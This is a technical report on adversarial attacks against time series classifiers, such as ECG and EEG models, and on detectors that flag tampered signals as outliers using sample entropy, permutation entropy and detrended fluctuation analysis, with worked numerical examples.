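# Detecting adversarial time series as statistical outliers, and how well the detectors hold up

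## Adversarial time series and the idea of detecting them as outliers

A time series is a sequence of measurements recorded over time, such as the voltage across a patient's chest or the power a household draws each minute. A classifier is a model that assigns a label to such a series. An adversarial time series is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers first described these attacks on image classifiers. In 2019, Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied them to time series from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled datasets from the University of California, Riverside.

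One family of defences leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a separate test for whether an input has been tampered with. The detectors in this report use outlier detection. They compute a few statistics of each incoming series and flag the series if these do not match the same statistics for clean signals.

### A worked case: the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used 8,528 single-lead recordings, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long, in four classes: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms, and noise. Their classifier, a 13-layer neural network that had won a public competition on these data in 2017, reached an accuracy of 0.88 on recordings held back from training. They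 then added a small, smooth signal, computed from the network itself, to each test recording. This changed the network's label for 74% of the recordings it had labelled correctly. In one example, the network labelled the original trace as normal rhythm with 99% confidence and the altered trace as atrial fibrillation with 100%.

The altered traces would not count as attacks if the changes had turned normal heartbeats into diseased ones. To check this, two clinical specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they put both traces in the same class for 246.5 of the pairs.

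Han and colleagues fed their altered recordings straight into the network, which is easier than tampering at the sensor. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that injected adversarial heartbeats into the readings of a real ECG sensor. The generator changed the diagnosis in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts over two minutes. Adversarial changes can also fool models that forecast a series rather than label it. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) raised the forecasting error on a household electricity dataset by a factor of up to 2.17 while altering fewer than 10% of the time steps.

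### How the attacks compute the change

Write the clean series as x, with values x(1), x(2), …, x(T). The attacker adds a perturbation η, one number per time step. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed at any single step:

‖η‖∞ = max over t of |η(t)| ≤ ε

The maximum norm caps the largest single change but doesn't limit how many steps the attacker alters. Work on the UCR archive usually sets this cap, ε, to 0.1. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar (2023), in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, report a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels for the attacked series, so the perturbation has about one hundredth of the signal's power.

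In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can overturn a diagnosis. It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the series has 1,000 steps and every weight has size 0.05, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each value by at most 0.1 raises it by that amount where the weight is positive and lowers it by that amount where the weight is negative. Every change then increases the total, which rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the total by about 0.16. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, with the gradient in place of the weights.

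Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, y is the true label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The gradient ∇ₓ L measures how the loss responds to a small increase in the value at each time step. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so the value at every time step with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε, however sensitive the classifier is at that point.

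Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this single jump into a loop, the basic iterative method (BIM):

x′₀ = x,  x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip { x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x′ₖ), y)) }

Each round takes a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient at the new position. Clip then limits every value to the range from x(t) − ε to x(t) + ε. In the attacked version of the UCR archive that many detector papers use, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, with ten rounds, so a value reaches the limit after two steps in the same direction, and any further steps that way are clipped. On images, Kurakin and colleagues found that the iterative method produced finer perturbations than FGSM and fooled the classifier more often, though neither method guarantees a wrong label.

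Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop, commonly started from a random point inside the budget, although Han and colleagues use the name for a loop that starts at x. The momentum iterative method (MIM) uses the sign of a running total of past gradients, which keeps the direction steadier between rounds.

### Why the change leaves a trace

The table shows a made-up example of how a sign-based step changes a signal. The step applies the same pattern of signs, with ε = 0.1, to a nearly flat stretch and a steep one.

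| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + | + | − | + |
| Flat stretch, clean | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Flat stretch, attacked | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| Steep stretch, clean | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Steep stretch, attacked | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.10 |

The attacker used the same budget in both stretches. The steep stretch still climbs at every step, and its standard deviation (a measure of spread) rises by about 1%. In the flat stretch, neighbouring values used to differ by at most 0.01 and now differ by as much as 0.21, and the standard deviation is nearly twelve times what it was.

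How well the steep stretch hides the tampering depends on the statistic. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, measure smoothness by the second difference, x(t−1) − 2x(t) + x(t+1), which is zero on any straight line, level or sloping. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0002 in the clean flat stretch and to 0.41 after the attack. For the steep stretch the figures are 0 and 0.40. A measure of spread all but misses the tampering on the slope, then, while a measure of bend picks it up equally well in both places. (A real heartbeat has sharp peaks as well as straight slopes, and near a peak the second difference is large to begin with.)

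Attacks on real series show the same thing. *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the spread of a BIM-altered series with that of the original in windows of five steps. The ratio of altered to original spread stayed below 5 where the original varied a lot. In a part where the original varied little, the ratio exceeded 5 at almost every point, and the difference was visible to the naked eye. Pialla and colleagues describe the typical BIM perturbation as a sawtooth between −ε and +ε, caused by the clipping. In ECGs the artefact looks like a square wave. Han and colleagues showed their specialists 100 pairs of traces, each an original and a PGD-altered version, and they identified the altered one 95% of the time.

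All these marks have the same cause. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out, for forecasting models, that early attacks treated a series as a one-dimensional image and ignored how each value depends on earlier ones. A small change of fixed size to every pixel rarely disturbs the overall structure of a photograph, but a flat stretch of a heartbeat recording varies so little that a change of the same size may be its largest feature.

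### The outlier assumption

Outlier detection assumes that tampering moves an input away from the distribution of clean signals. Because a detector uses a handful of statistics rather than the whole series, the change must also show up in those statistics.

Treating adversarial time series as outliers is attractive because the defender needs no examples of attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) used this approach against FGSM and BIM. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar kept it in their later detector, reasoning that users will rarely have adversarial examples to learn from. *DODEM* (2023), a defence for industrial sensor data, gives the similar reason that tampered data are far scarcer than normal data. A detector trained on known attacks could also learn the quirks of those attacks.

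The assumption can fail in either direction. Some clean signals are unusual. In the heartbeat data, 758 of the 8,528 recordings (about 9%) show atrial fibrillation. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar set their model to treat roughly a tenth of its clean training signals as outliers, which is a common choice. The same share of the heartbeat data would be about 853 recordings, enough in the worst case to include every recording with atrial fibrillation. There is no reason to expect anything so extreme, but an overall false-alarm rate can look tolerable even when most of the false alarms are for sick patients.

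Sensors also add noise, without any attacker. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* examines electrode movement, patient motion and slow drift of the baseline. Combined, they lowered the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed and false labels, by about 0.1 to 0.2. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested whether their statistics could tell noise from tampering by adding random noise to clean series at the same 20 decibels as the attacks. On two datasets, the noisy series formed a cluster separate from both the clean and the adversarial ones. They read this as a success, but it is a mixed one for a detector that has learned only what clean signals look like. Such a detector would flag the noisy series too, because they lie well away from the clean ones, and it would need a further step to tell noise from tampering.

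Outlier detection fails more seriously when the tampering stays inside the distribution. An adversarial series need not have jagged edges. Han and colleagues removed them by averaging the perturbation over neighbouring time steps while optimising it, and specialists then picked out the altered trace in only 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The team also produced 1,000 variants of one adversarial trace by adding a little noise and smoothing again, and the network mislabelled all of them. An attacker with that many candidates can look for one whose statistics are ordinary. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (2022) goes further and builds the attack around constraints on the clean signal's statistics.

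### What the attacker may know

Papers do not always distinguish between an attacker's knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute the gradients in the formulas above. With black-box access, the attacker has much less. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, adopted a strict version in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels and has no access to the training data. They trained a substitute network to copy those labels and then attacked the substitute, because a series that fools one model often fools another. The classifiers they targeted were vulnerable on all 42 UCR datasets they tried, so keeping the classifier secret gives limited protection.

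The weakest attacker a detector can face computes the change against the classifier alone. Such detector-unaware attacks include the standard forms of FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar tested their detector under this condition, which they call "gray-box", and left attackers who know the defence to future work.

An attacker who knows only that some detector exists can still take general precautions, such as using a smaller budget, a smoother perturbation or fewer altered steps. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the measures, the learned model of clean signals and the threshold, and can search for a series that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), which proposes a detector for energy forecasting, likewise defines the adaptive attacker as one with full knowledge of the specific defence. Knowing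 a detector does not imply being able to switch it off. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, for instance, give their attacker the forecasting model's internals but no power to modify the model or the anomaly detector.

### Detection beside other defences

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. In the first large demonstration, on images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method requires a new training run on more data. Pialla and colleagues doubled the training set for each dataset they defended this way, and strong versions have to recompute the attacks as the network changes. Han and colleagues also object that the method protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. An adversarially trained classifier labels every input without flagging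 attacks, and it can be confident when it is wrong. The digit classifier's average confidence was 81.4% on the examples that still fooled it.

A second approach, often called purification, tries to remove the perturbation before the series reaches the classifier. The classifier does not need retraining, but the cleaning model has to process every input, and the delay matters when data arrive in real time. Purification also alters clean signals along with tampered ones. In an ECG, it might smooth away fine detail that indicates disease. It also does not flag tampered inputs unless the designer adds an alarm.

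Detection is the easiest of these to add. Kim and colleagues point out that adversarial training takes a lot of computing, whereas a defender can attach a detector after training without changing the classifier. But a detector cannot supply the right answer. After an alarm, somebody has to repeat the recording, send it to a cardiologist, or do without it, and an electricity network may need to act before any of that can happen. When attacks are rare, most of this work can go to false alarms. If one series in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption could also set off alarms on purpose.

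Han and colleagues suggest a different kind of protection, which is to certify the data's provenance by guaranteeing that nobody has altered it between the recording device and the analysis. This would deal with tampering in storage or in transit, but it would probably do little against a signal generator at the sensor, because the device would certify the false heartbeat as a true recording.

### The parts of a detector

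The detectors in the following sections share much the same plan and differ mainly in the statistics they use. Each takes a signal, either a whole series or a window cut from a longer stream, and computes a short list of numbers, called measures, that should change under tampering and stay stable otherwise. *DODEM* uses four hand-picked measures, including sample entropy, which gauges irregularity, and adds features that a neural network learns. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar use six measures, all computed from an image of the signal.

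The next part is the normality model, which describes clean signals and is learned only from them. It can be as simple as a range for one number, but more often it is a boundary around a cloud of points, each representing the measures of one clean series. The model gives each new input a score, in effect its distance from the clean examples. If the score is within a threshold, the series goes on to the classifier, or keeps its label if it has already been classified. Otherwise, the detector flags it.

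The flat stretch from the table can serve as an example. Suppose the detector measures only the standard deviation, which ranges from 0.005 to 0.02 in clean flat stretches, and the defender sets the threshold at 0.03 to leave some room for noise. The detector passes the clean stretch, which has a standard deviation of 0.008, and flags the attacked one, which has 0.095. It also flags a stretch in which a loose electrode raises the standard deviation to 0.04. An attacker who cuts the budget from 0.1 to 0.02 gets a standard deviation of about 0.021 and passes, but the attack then pushes the classifier only a fifth as far. In the linear example above, the total would move by 1 instead of 5. Whether that is enough to change the label depends on how close the series already was to the boundary between two labels.

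## Entropy measures of irregularity

Unlike the standard deviation, entropy measures depend on the order of a signal's values. Randomly shuffling a heartbeat recording destroys its rhythm but leaves its standard deviation unchanged. Entropy is low when one stretch of a signal predicts the next well, as in a steady rhythm, and high when it predicts the next poorly, as in random noise. An attack adds jitter that has little to do with the signal's own rhythm, which should raise the entropy. It often does, but in some signals the entropy barely changes, and in others it falls.

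### Sample entropy, step by step

Richman and Moorman (2000), in *Physiological time-series analysis using approximate entropy and sample entropy*, introduced sample entropy for heart and circulation data, which tend to be short and noisy. The calculation has two settings, a template length m (often 2) and a tolerance r (usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series). For a series of N values, the calculation is as follows.

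1. Take every run of m consecutive values that has another value after it. These N − m runs are the templates.
2. Compare every template with every other one, but never with itself. The distance between two templates is the largest difference between corresponding values, so (1, 2) and (1.1, 2.3) are 0.3 apart.
3. Count the pairs of templates that are no more than r apart. This number is B.
4. Extend both templates in each of those pairs by their next value, and count the pairs that are still no more than r apart. This number is A.
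5. The sample entropy is −ln(A/B).

The ratio A/B estimates the chance that two matching stretches still match one step later. If all matching pairs do, the ratio is 1 and the entropy is 0. The entropy is 0.69 if half of them do and 2.3 if one in ten does.

### A worked example

The series below goes through the same six-step cycle twice. The attack adds or subtracts 0.1 at each position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
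|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | − | − | + |
| Attacked | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

With m = 2, the templates start at positions 1 to 10. The standard deviation of the clean series is 0.96, so r is about 0.19. The template at position 1, (0, 1), repeats at position 7. Likewise, position 2 matches position 8, 3 matches 9, and 4 matches 10, so B = 4. The next values also match in all four pairs, so A = 4 and the sample entropy is −ln(4/4) = 0.

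Position 11 also starts a run of two values, (2, 1), which matches the run at position 5. The series ends after this run, so the pair could add to B but never to A. Counting it would give a perfectly regular series an entropy of ln(5/4) = 0.22. Richman, Lake and Moorman (2004), in *Sample Entropy*, leave out the last run for this reason and note that the omission hardly matters in a long series.

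In the attacked series, the two cycles differ only at the peaks, which are now 3.1 and 2.9. The gap of 0.2 is just wider than r, which is still about 0.19. The templates at positions 3 and 9 no longer match because they contain the peaks, and the same is true of those at 4 and 10. The templates at 2 and 8 still match, but they stop matching when extended by one point to include the peak. Only the pair at 1 and 7 still matches after being extended. That leaves B = 2 and A = 1, so the entropy rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the standard deviation drops by about 2%.

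Small changes to the attack would have hidden it. With a budget of 0.09, the peaks would be 0.18 apart, all four pairs would still match, and the entropy would stay at 0. The entropy would also stay at 0 if the attacker used the same six signs in both cycles, because matching values would then move together. Attacks designed to leave the entropy unchanged rely on changes like these.

The usual settings put tampering close to this edge. Attacks on the UCR archive typically allow changes of 0.1, so two equal values pushed in opposite directions can end up 0.2 apart. That is also the usual tolerance for a series scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The result can then depend on whether a distance of exactly r counts as a match, which it does for Richman and colleagues but not under the formula that Kim and colleagues give.

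### Regular and irregular signals

Tampering raised the entropy in the example because it broke many of the clean series' matches. A signal that is already irregular has few matches to break. Suppose every value is an independent draw from a bell curve. Two such values lie within 0.2 standard deviations of each other about 11% of the time, whatever came before them, so the sample entropy is about −ln 0.11, or 2.2. Adding more independent bell-curve noise leaves it at 2.2, because the tolerance grows with the standard deviation. An attack on such a signal may therefore change the classifier's label but barely change the sample entropy.

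An attack can also lower the entropy. A flat stretch that contains only sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 again has an entropy of about 2.2. If the attack adds and subtracts 0.1 at alternate time steps, the standard deviation rises to about 0.1 and the tolerance to about 0.02, which is wide enough to cover most of the sensor noise. The regular zigzag then dominates, and the entropy drops to about 0.17. Real attacks rarely alternate so regularly, but a detector that flagged only high entropy would miss one that did, so the detector's normal range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

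Kim and colleagues found some evidence that tampering is easier to detect in regular signals. They computed sample entropy and DFA for clean and attacked series, and trained support vector machines to separate the two. On OliveOil, a set of smooth food spectra, accuracy on the mix of clean and attacked series was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every combination of classifier and simple attack. On ShapeletSim, which is simulated noise with short shapes hidden in it, accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50. The pattern has exceptions. Arterial pressure in pigs follows a regular beat, yet accuracy on that dataset was only 0.51 to 0.53. Because the support vector machines used both measures together, we can't tell from these results how much entropy contributed.

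### How approximate entropy differs

Sample entropy is a revision of approximate entropy, which Steven Pincus introduced in 1991. Both measures compare templates and check whether matches continue, but approximate entropy also lets each template match itself. It takes a logarithm for each template and averages the results, whereas sample entropy adds up all the matches before taking a single logarithm.

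Pincus allowed self-matches so that no template would have zero matches, which would leave its logarithm undefined. This biases the measure towards order. A template that resembles nothing else in the series still matches itself, both initially and one step later, so it counts as perfectly predictable. In the attacked series above, six of the ten templates match only themselves. The templates at 2 and 8 contribute ln 2 each and all the others contribute 0, so the approximate entropy is 2 × 0.69 / 10 = 0.14, a fifth of the sample entropy. The bias is awkward for a detector because tampering that destroys matches leaves more templates matching only themselves.

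Pincus accepted that approximate entropy values were biased but argued that they still ranked signals correctly by regularity. Richman and colleagues report that sample entropy preserves such rankings more often. Richman and Moorman tested both measures on random numbers with known statistical properties, and sample entropy agreed with theory much more closely over a broad range of conditions. PhysioNet, a public library of physiological recordings and software, supplies a program for sample entropy but none for approximate entropy. PhysioNet's *Approximate Entropy (ApEn)* cites the measure's weaknesses and Pincus's wishes as the reasons.

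Approximate entropy is still useful because it is closer to Claude Shannon's definition of information and has an additive property that sample entropy does not strictly have. The tutorial *Approximate Entropy and Sample Entropy* notes that the two measures rest on different theoretical ideas, a difference users tend to ignore.

### Short series and the choice of settings

Without self-matches, sample entropy can be undefined. If the attacker in the worked example had subtracted 0.1 at position 9 instead of adding it, the templates at 1 and 7 would still match, but their next values would be 2.1 and 1.9, too far apart to count. Then B = 1 and A = 0, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. If there are no matches at all, the ratio is 0/0. A detector needs a rule for these cases. Discarding such series would be a poor choice because the tampering may have destroyed the matches. One option is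 to substitute the largest finite value possible for that length, which is the logarithm of the number of template pairs. For 12 values and m = 2, this is ln 45, or 3.8.

A sample entropy value based on only a few matches is unreliable, even when it is defined. Richman and colleagues give an approximate confidence interval for it. Without their correction for overlapping templates, the interval for the attacked series is 0.69 ± 1.39. With B = 2,000 and the same ratio, it would narrow to ± 0.04. A threshold that suits series of several thousand steps can therefore be far too strict for series of a hundred, because the clean values vary more. The largest possible value also depends on N, so comparing series of different lengths needs care.

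The template length m and the tolerance r have opposite effects on the number of matches. Longer templates carry more information about what comes next but have fewer matches. A tolerance below the sensor noise rejects stretches that are really alike, while a wide one accepts nearly everything. Richman and colleagues choose m by fitting an autoregressive model, which predicts each value from earlier ones, and taking the number of past values that works best. They then pick the r that gives the smallest relative error. They see no reason to expect one choice to suit all data. Kim and colleagues computed their measures at lengths of 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps instead of choosing one. Moorman (2017) presents a correction for differences in r that adds ln(2r) to the sample entropy.

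Sample entropy can also depend on the signal's scale. PhysioNet's *Sample Entropy estimation using sampen* describes a program whose default tolerance is 0.2 in the signal's own units, unless the user chooses to normalise the data first. Converting a recording from millivolts to microvolts makes every difference a thousand times larger, so nearly all the matches disappear. Normalising prevents this, but it also makes signals that differ only in size indistinguishable.

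Because the tolerance is tied to the standard deviation, a single spike can distort the entropy. If a stray reading of 10 is added to the start of the attacked series in the example, the standard deviation rises to 2.4 and the tolerance to 0.49, the peaks at 3.1 and 2.9 match again, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0. The clean series with the same stray reading also has an entropy of 0, so entropy no longer distinguishes the two. A loose electrode could produce such a reading by accident. Richman and colleagues therefore warn that a low sample entropy can reflect either order or spikes. They suggest basing the tolerance r on the typical change from one step to the next, which gives spikes less weight. This only partly protects against an attack, because a sign-based perturbation increases those same step-to-step changes.

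This ambiguity matters less in outlier detection than in medicine, because a detector only has to flag a low value as unusual, whereas a physiologist needs to know whether it reflects a regular heartbeat. Richman and colleagues consider sample entropy very good at picking out atypical stretches, whatever the cause. The cause matters again once a stretch has been flagged, because someone then has to decide whether to suspect the patient's heart, the electrode or an attacker.

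The sampling rate also affects the entropy. In a recording with hundreds of readings per second, the signal barely changes between readings, so neighbouring templates are nearly identical and match each other. This lowers the entropy for reasons unrelated to the rhythm. One remedy is to ignore pairs of templates that overlap, which removes only about 2m/N of the comparisons. Another, multiscale entropy, averages the series in blocks before counting matches. This brings out slower rhythms, but it would also cancel much of the rapid jitter that a tampering detector needs to measure.

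### Permutation entropy

Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe proposed an entropy that needs no tolerance. Permutation entropy looks only at which values are larger than which. For an order of 3, it takes every run of three consecutive values and records their ranking, such as rising throughout, falling throughout, or highest in the middle. There are 3! = 6 possible rankings. If p(j) is the share of runs with ranking j, the normalised entropy is

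H = −(1 / ln 3!) · Σ p(j) ln p(j)

Normalized permutation entropy is 0 when every run of three values has the same ranking and 1 when all six possible rankings are equally common. Multiplying the signal by a constant doesn't change the entropy, and a single spike affects only the few runs that contain it.

In the worked example, permutation entropy is 0.71 both before and after the attack, if equal values are ranked in order of appearance. Neighbouring values there are a full unit apart, so changes of 0.1 cannot reverse their order. The changes break some ties, but the four new rankings are as common as the four they replace. On a flat stretch, the same changes reorder almost all the values. They raise permutation entropy from 0.58 to 0.77 in the flat stretch from the first section's table, although six values are far too few for a reliable estimate. The measure therefore responds to the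 attack where the signal changes little from step to step, but not where each step exceeds twice the budget.

### How the measures respond to noise

*Detection and Comparative Evaluation of Noise Perturbations in Dynamical Systems* (Mallinger, Raubitzek and colleagues, 2025) compared how reliably 18 measures, including the sample, approximate and permutation entropies, respond to a disturbance. The disturbances were ordinary noise rather than attacks. The signals were all simulated and came from an artificial ECG and two textbook chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler equations, whose solutions never settle into a repeating cycle.

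They scaled every signal to a standard deviation of 1 and added one of three disturbances, each at three strengths. The first was Gaussian noise, independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The second was pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The third was a slow sine wave of about one cycle every two seconds. The weakest Gaussian noise has the same average power as a perturbation that moves every value by 0.1, which is the size of a typical attack.

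A model built from decision trees then classified the disturbance using the 18 measures, computed on segments of 300 steps. It distinguished clean signals from noisy ones without error on all three sources. It also identified the type and strength of the noise correctly every time for the two chaotic systems, but only about 89% of the time for the ECG, where it mostly confused different strengths of the same noise.

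The most useful measures varied with the signal and the task. For detecting noise in the ECG, the model relied far more on sample entropy than on any other measure. In the chaotic systems, simple measures of spread and step-to-step change were enough. DFA helped grade noise strength in the Rössler system but was of little use for the ECG or the Lorenz system. One entropy, computed from a matrix of overlapping signal windows, rose with noise in the ECG and the Rössler system but sometimes fell in the Lorenz system. The study concludes that no general rule links a given measure to noise strength, because the relationship depends on the system's geometry, autocorrelation and timescale.

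These accuracies do not carry over to a tampering detector, because the model was trained on labelled examples of the same disturbances it later had to recognise, while a normality model is trained only on clean signals. Mallinger and colleagues call for tests on real recordings, and caution that the rankings of the measures depend partly on how the decision trees happened to grow. The results for the slow sine wave are perhaps the most relevant to an attacker. In the ECG, the sine wave changed the profile of measures less than the other disturbances did, because it hardly altered the fine detail. A smooth adversarial perturbation could stay close to the clean profile for the same reason.

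### Covariance entropy for several channels

All the entropies so far treat a signal as a single sequence, but an electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from many electrodes at once, and neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same activity. Brain-computer interfaces use these recordings to control external devices, so a misread signal can have physical consequences. Research on detecting attacks on these interfaces is recent. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) claims to be the first study of the problem.

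*Enhancing Adversarial Attack Detection in EEG Signals With Covariance Entropy* proposes a measure that accounts for variance between channels and the correlation among them. A textbook formula, though not the definition of covariance entropy, shows why correlation can help. For two channels that follow a joint normal distribution, the entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.99, so the determinant is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Adding an independent perturbation with a variance of 0.01 to each channel raises each channel's variance by only 1% and its individual entropy by 0.005. However, the determinant roughly doubles, to 0.0400, and the joint entropy rises by 0.35. The perturbation is easier to detect in the joint entropy than in either channel alone because it weakens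 the correlation between the channels.

The study of covariance entropy tested the measure on various noisy signals and adversarial attacks, and concluded that it is valuable for detecting contamination, which includes both noise and tampering. *A Novel Entropy Metric for Unified Analysis of Temporal, Spatial, and Spectral* (Arpaia, Cacciapuoti and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to noise among the limitations of traditional entropy methods for EEG. A tampering detector depends on this sensitivity, which also causes many of its false alarms.

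An attacker can also imitate the correlation between channels. If the perturbation in the example is identical in both channels, the determinant rises only from 0.0199 to 0.0201, and the joint entropy rises by about 0.005. Using the same perturbation in both channels limits the attacker, since the change that best misleads the classifier may differ between electrodes.

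## Measures from nonlinear dynamics: fluctuation analysis and Lyapunov exponents

Detectors also use two measures from nonlinear dynamics. Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures how far a signal strays from its local trend over windows of different lengths. Lyapunov exponents measure how fast a small difference between two states of a system grows. DFA responds to tampering for reasons unrelated to chaos, although papers on detection often group it with Lyapunov exponents and sample entropy as "chaos-theoretic" measures. Lyapunov exponents do concern chaos, but they are hard to estimate from the short, noisy signals that detectors usually receive.

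### Detrended fluctuation analysis, step by step

PhysioNet traces DFA to *Mosaic organization of DNA nucleotides* (1994), in which Peng, Buldyrev and colleagues studied whether distant parts of a DNA sequence are correlated. DNA has patches of differing composition, so they needed a method that would separate the effect of these patches from long-range correlation. The calculation has five steps.

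1. Subtract the mean of the series from every value.
2. Take the running sum of the results.
3. Cut the running sum into windows of w steps.
4. Fit a straight line to the running sum in each window.
5. Take the root-mean-square gap between the running sum and the fitted lines, over all windows. This is the fluctuation, F(w).

The table applies these steps, with w = 3, to the attacked flat stretch from the first section.

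| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked value | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| After subtracting the mean | 0.057 | −0.133 | 0.077 | 0.077 | −0.133 | 0.057 |
| Running sum | 0.057 | −0.077 | 0.000 | 0.077 | −0.057 | 0.000 |
| Gap from the fitted line | 0.035 | −0.070 | 0.035 | 0.032 | −0.063 | 0.032 |

The root-mean-square of the last row is 0.047, compared with 0.0024 for the clean flat stretch, so the attack raises F(3) about twentyfold. In the steep stretch, it raises F(3) by 50%, from 0.094 to 0.141. DFA therefore detects tampering on a slope, which barely changed the standard deviation.

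Repeating the calculation for several window lengths and plotting log F(w) against log w often gives a roughly straight line, whose slope is the scaling exponent. For white noise, in which every value is independent of the others, the exponent is about 0.5 because the running sum is a random walk, and its typical distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the square root of the elapsed time. An exponent above 0.5 means high values tend to follow high values, and one below 0.5 means highs and lows tend to alternate.

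A detector can use either the exponent or the fluctuations F(w) themselves. The exponent is the same whether the signal is measured in millivolts or microvolts, whereas F(w) grows in proportion to the signal and so needs normalised data. But the exponent reduces the fluctuations at all window lengths to one number, even though tampering affects some lengths more than others.

### Why short windows carry the evidence

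Suppose a clean signal rises by b at every step. Its running sum is a parabola, and the best straight line through w steps of it misses by about 0.037·b·w². Suppose also that an attack adds or subtracts ε at each step, with random signs. The running sum of the perturbation is a random walk, which the line misses by about 0.26·ε·√w. (The constants are 1/√720 and 1/√15.) The two parts are unrelated, so their squares add. With b = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

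| Window length w | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(w), clean signal | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.298 | 1.193 |
| F(w), perturbation alone | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.163 |
| F(w), attacked signal | 0.061 | 0.111 | 0.320 | 1.204 |
| Attacked ÷ clean | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The attack roughly triples F in windows of 5 steps but adds only about 1% in windows of 40. The trend's contribution to F grows with the square of the window length, while the perturbation's grows only with its square root, so the perturbation is harder to detect in long windows. The two contributions are equal at about 11 steps here, and at (6.9·ε/b)^(2/3) steps in general. For a signal ten times flatter, they are equal at about 49 steps. For one ten times steeper, they are equal at 2.3 steps, which is too short to use because a line always fits two points exactly.

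The same applies to the scaling exponent, which is 2 for the clean signal. After the attack, it falls to about 1.4 when fitted over all four windows in the table, but only to 1.9 when fitted just between 20 and 40 steps. A detector could easily classify the smaller drop as natural variation.

Attacks are harder to detect in real signals than in this ramp because real signals are steep in some places and flat in others. F(w) pools the squared gaps from all windows, so the steep windows dominate the result. Suppose a tenth of the windows fall on a heartbeat's peak, where the signal changes by 0.4 per step, and the rest have a slope of 0.02. The attack then raises F(5) by only about 11%, instead of tripling it. A detector that kept a separate value for each window, or took the median, would lose less sensitivity.

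The pattern of signs also affects F. If the attack alternates between +ε and −ε, the running sum flips between two values and F stays near ε/2 however long the window is, which makes short windows even more important. If the attacker holds the same sign for longer than the window, the running sum gains a linear trend, which DFA removes. Only windows in which the sign switches would still show the change.

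Kim and colleagues used F(w) itself as a feature, with window lengths of at most 9 steps, all below the crossover in the example. They report better detection rates than Abdu-Aguye and colleagues obtained with the same two kinds of measure, DFA and sample entropy. The window lengths may not explain all of the improvement, because Kim and colleagues also trained their detector on attacked examples, while the earlier outlier detector was trained without them.

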